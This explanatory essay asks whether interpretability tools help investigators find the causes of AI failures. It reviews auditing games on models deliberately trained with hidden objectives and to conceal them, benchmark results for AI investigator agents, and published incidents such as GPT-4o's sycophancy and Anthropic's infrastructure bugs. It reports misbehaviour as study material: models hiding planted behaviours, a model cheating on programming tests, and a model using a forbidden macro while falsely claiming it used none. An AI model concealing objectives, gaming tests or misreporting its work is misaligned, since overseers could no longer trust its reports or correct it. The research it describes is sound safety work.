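*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a harder test. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study had supposedly found 52 biases shared by all reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. For example, reward models were said to give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

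Four teams who didn't know any of this then looked for the hidden objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. This is a good argument for giving investigators access, but it doesn't favor any particular method, because the successful teams could both search the training data and examine the activations.

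People who know the answer can't play again, so researchers have since repeated the game with AI agents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an agent different combinations of tools, including a sparse autoencoder and their verbaliser, which describes activations in words. To succeed, an agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Listing odd habits, such as adding chocolate, was not enough.

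With the verbaliser, some agents succeeded without seeing any training data. A typical successful agent got the model to write a recipe with chocolate, read the descriptions of the model's activations, and found the chocolate described as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. It had features for individual biases, but none for the idea that connected them.

The verbaliser's success depended on a few choices. It had to read a layer just before the middle of the model, because a version that read a later layer described individual biases but not the objective behind them. The researchers made the verbaliser from a copy of the sabotaged model, which had read the invented study. They also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from activations, which they thought the old rules undervalued.

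Plain text search was sometimes enough to find the cause. When agents could search only the text from the first stage of training, which included the invented study, they often found the study almost at once, and the verbaliser added nothing. They did worse when they could also search the data from later training, because they expected the cause to be there and mostly looked in the wrong place. A crash investigator who assumes that the fault lies in the network could lose time in the same way.

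### Which tools help an AI investigator?

Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 sabotaged models so that they could test tools on more than a single case. They gave each copy of the language model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and trained it not to admit to the behaviour. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every copy 16 times with each set of tools, ending each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

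| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many fixed openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Reports from another automated audit | 30.9% |
| Activations shifted towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second model to write many varied prompts and collect the answers, rather than examining the internals of the model being investigated. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

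Tools that read or changed activations helped only with some models. On the copies that were easiest to investigate, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On copies trained harder not to confess, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders clearly helped in one case, where the agent discovered a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with them and 1 of 16 without them. With other tools, the agent found it in 14 or 15 runs.

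Agents often missed the cause even when they had the right evidence. In one copy that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue. The agents still asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. In other cases, agents with a tool missed what they would have found without it. Agents with ordinary chat found an exaggerated concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but those that also had reports from another audit found it in only 37. The agents with reports asked the model far fewer questions of their own, and many of those questions were about suspicions taken from the reports. The same reports helped agents detect another behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, in 41 runs instead of 17.

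The scoring was also more lenient than an accident investigation would be. An investigator who names ten possible causes, one of them correct, has made a useful start but can't yet recommend a repair. The agent was a small model, so a more capable one might use the same tools better.

In Karvonen and colleagues' tests on unplanted behaviours, activation tools did not improve agents' predictions of which edits to a prompt would change an answer. Using stronger agents didn't help, and the result was the same with leading models from three companies. The researchers also let Claude Fable 5 work overnight on better prompts and settings for the tools, with no improvement. In their November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues describe making such tools clearly useful to AI investigators as an open challenge, but they rely on this same study, so the review is not independent evidence.

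Editing the prompt and running the model again did help find causes. To create their test, Karvonen and colleagues had an agent do this for thousands of odd answers, typically 10 to 15 times each. It found, for example, that a model had invented a file name because of an instruction to reply with "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model replied that the file was missing. Each investigation cost one or two dollars in agent fees, excluding the cost of running the model under study. The agent's written explanations could still be partly wrong, so the researchers used only the measured effects of the edits as their answer key.

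### What happened in real incidents

AI companies have published accounts of a few failures in their own products. These failures resemble accidents more than planted faults do, because nobody knew the cause at the start. But the companies chose what to publish, and no outside body investigated.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

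OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, an explanation the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called "relatively thin". The Decoder (2025) reports that training had given too much weight to users' "thumbs up" ratings. OpenAI then published a longer account of how it trains and tests updates, which Willison compared to a good report on a service outage.

This explanation draws on records of what OpenAI had changed, and the comparison with the previous version supports it. If the flattery appears with an update and disappears when the company restores the old model, the update is almost certainly responsible. But an update can contain many changes, and a rollback removes them all. To show that the ratings were the cause, engineers would have to train the same update without them and check whether the flattery went away. OpenAI could protect its users without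 this test, but would need it to know which change to avoid next time.

The second case shows how misleading it can be to start with the network. In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says that the first complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and that the company opened an investigation in late August, when they had become more frequent. It found three separate faults, which InfoQ (2025) summarises:

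- A routing error, connected with the length of text a model can handle, affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour.
- Wrongly configured servers corrupted some of the text that three models generated.
- A bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, disrupted the selection of the highest-scoring tokens. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

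The faults overlapped in time and produced different symptoms on different types of hardware, so the complaints didn't point to any one cause. By September 12, Anthropic had identified all three and put fixes or workarounds in place, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

None of these faults was in what the models had learned. With the compiler bug, a model could have computed sensible scores for every token, and the software could still have picked a bad one. Someone studying the model's features might have spent weeks on interesting patterns. Replaying the affected requests on another type of hardware would have been more useful, because a normal answer there would have led investigators to look at the servers and software.

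Complaints played a large part in both incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents. They recommend that companies keep technical logs as well as records of changes made after release and who approved them. OpenAI's case supports this, since the activations behind a flattering answer would hardly show that someone had given a rating more weight.

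### Cases in which internals contributed

The clearest published cases in which engineers used a model's internals to diagnose an unplanned fault come from Anthropic's audits in 2026. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 answered a prompt in Russian, and descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian before it wrote any. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training data. To check the lead, they had replaced "vodka" in the prompt with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They had also examined five conversations in which the model switched languages, each time to a different one. In each, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the switch and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

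In another case, the model kept giving 48 as the answer to a problem, although its own calculations repeatedly came to 24. The researchers already suspected that it had memorised a wrong answer to the problem during training, and descriptions of its activations helped them trace the error to the training data.

Karvonen and colleagues question how much the internals added. They described four of the published cases without giving the causes, and asked two older Claude models to guess them. In at least 60 percent of attempts, the right cause was among the first three guesses. In the language-switching case, one model's first guess was right in 9 of 10 attempts, and the other's in 3 of 10. Three of the four researchers had helped develop the verbaliser, so they had no obvious reason to play down its value. But they knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, and may have included details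 that an engineer at the start of an investigation wouldn't have thought to mention.

Engineers also can't tell from a list of guesses where to look first. In the language case, the activations gave them a specific reason to search the training data for mismatched languages, and that search confirmed the cause. For this kind of failure, reading activations seems worth the effort when it leads to something engineers can check by other means.

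Investigators most need these explanations when no other evidence shows why a model acted, but relying on them is also riskiest then, because they can't be checked. During training, for example, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro (a shortcut in computer code) after being told not to, and added a line stating that it had used none. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader. The code shows what the model did, but nothing outside the activations confirms why.

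In each of these investigations, the company that built the model did the work, with access to the training data and to staff who knew the model's history. An outside investigator with only a car's log and a copy of its model's weights would find the same work much harder.

### How planted faults differ from accidents

Planted faults are easier to find than most causes of accidents in one important respect. Researchers usually install them with a short burst of training on a narrow subject, which leaves unusual traces in the activations. If a model has a secret word, for example, an investigator can look for a concept that is active even though nothing in the conversation mentions it. Karvonen and colleagues think this is why activation tools did well on planted faults and poorly on natural ones. The cause of a natural failure is often an ordinary part of the input, such as a variable name,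 which an investigator would expect to find in the activations anyway.

The failure to detect the Elantra in Philadelphia was probably more like the natural failures. A camera network should represent darkness, a person and a stopped car on such a road, so finding them in its activations would not be surprising either.

In other ways, planted faults are harder to find. Researchers trained most of these language models to hide what was wrong, which a car's camera network isn't trained to do. The agents in *AuditBench* also had to discover what the model did wrong, while a crash investigator starts with a known event and often knows when it happened to a fraction of a second. Low scores on *AuditBench* therefore don't mean that the same tools would fail after a crash. The more relevant warning is that a tool's usefulness depended so much on how researchers had installed the fault, because nobody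 can say which method most resembles the way a fault develops in a car's network.

Planting a fault also guarantees that the network contains one to find. After a real accident, the network may contain no fault, as with Anthropic's servers, or there may be several causes that did harm only in combination. A fairer test would use old failures that engineers have since explained and repaired, including some with causes outside the network. Investigators would get only the records that existed when the failure happened. The organisers could then count how often each method leads people to the real cause and how often it leads them to a fault that isn't there.

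### Stopping too soon

Convincing false leads are especially harmful because investigators may stop looking. In the exoskeleton exercise, Paul's account pointed to the machine, and so did the paramedic's difficulty in moving Paul's arm, which the stiff exoskeleton held in place. But the manager's story was easy to believe, because Paul had been in a fight, was upset and had ignored advice to stop work. If the investigators had accepted that story, the next power failure could have injured someone else, even someone calm.

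Methods that explain a network carry the same risk, because most of them return an answer whether or not the network was at fault. A verbaliser would have produced fluent descriptions for each of the badly routed requests to Claude. In *AuditBench*, shifting a model's activations towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and agents followed up these false reports instead of continuing with more productive questions.

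More detail can make an explanation more misleading. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to other models that had to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors, but they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. These misled strong predictors, which would have done better with the transcript alone. The test involved only AI readers, but a detailed explanation could similarly lead an experienced investigator to abandon a sound judgement of the evidence.

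A machine that explains itself aloud may be even more persuasive. Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues point out in *On robots with reasoning capabilities and human-like appearance and behaviour* that designers already use robots' accounts of their own actions to increase trust. In *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues planned for such accounts in the ethical black box, but insisted that investigators should not take them at face value and should weigh them alongside evidence from witnesses and experts.

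As a hypothetical example, suppose a tool offers a convincing cause in each of 100 investigations and is right in 60. If investigators accept every explanation, they close 40 cases with the wrong cause. Suppose they instead test each explanation by changing the supposed cause and running the network again. If the test rejects 35 of the 40 wrong explanations and 5 of the 60 right ones, 60 explanations remain, and 55 of them are right. The other 40 cases stay open, which is frustrating but better than repairing the wrong thing in 35 more cases.
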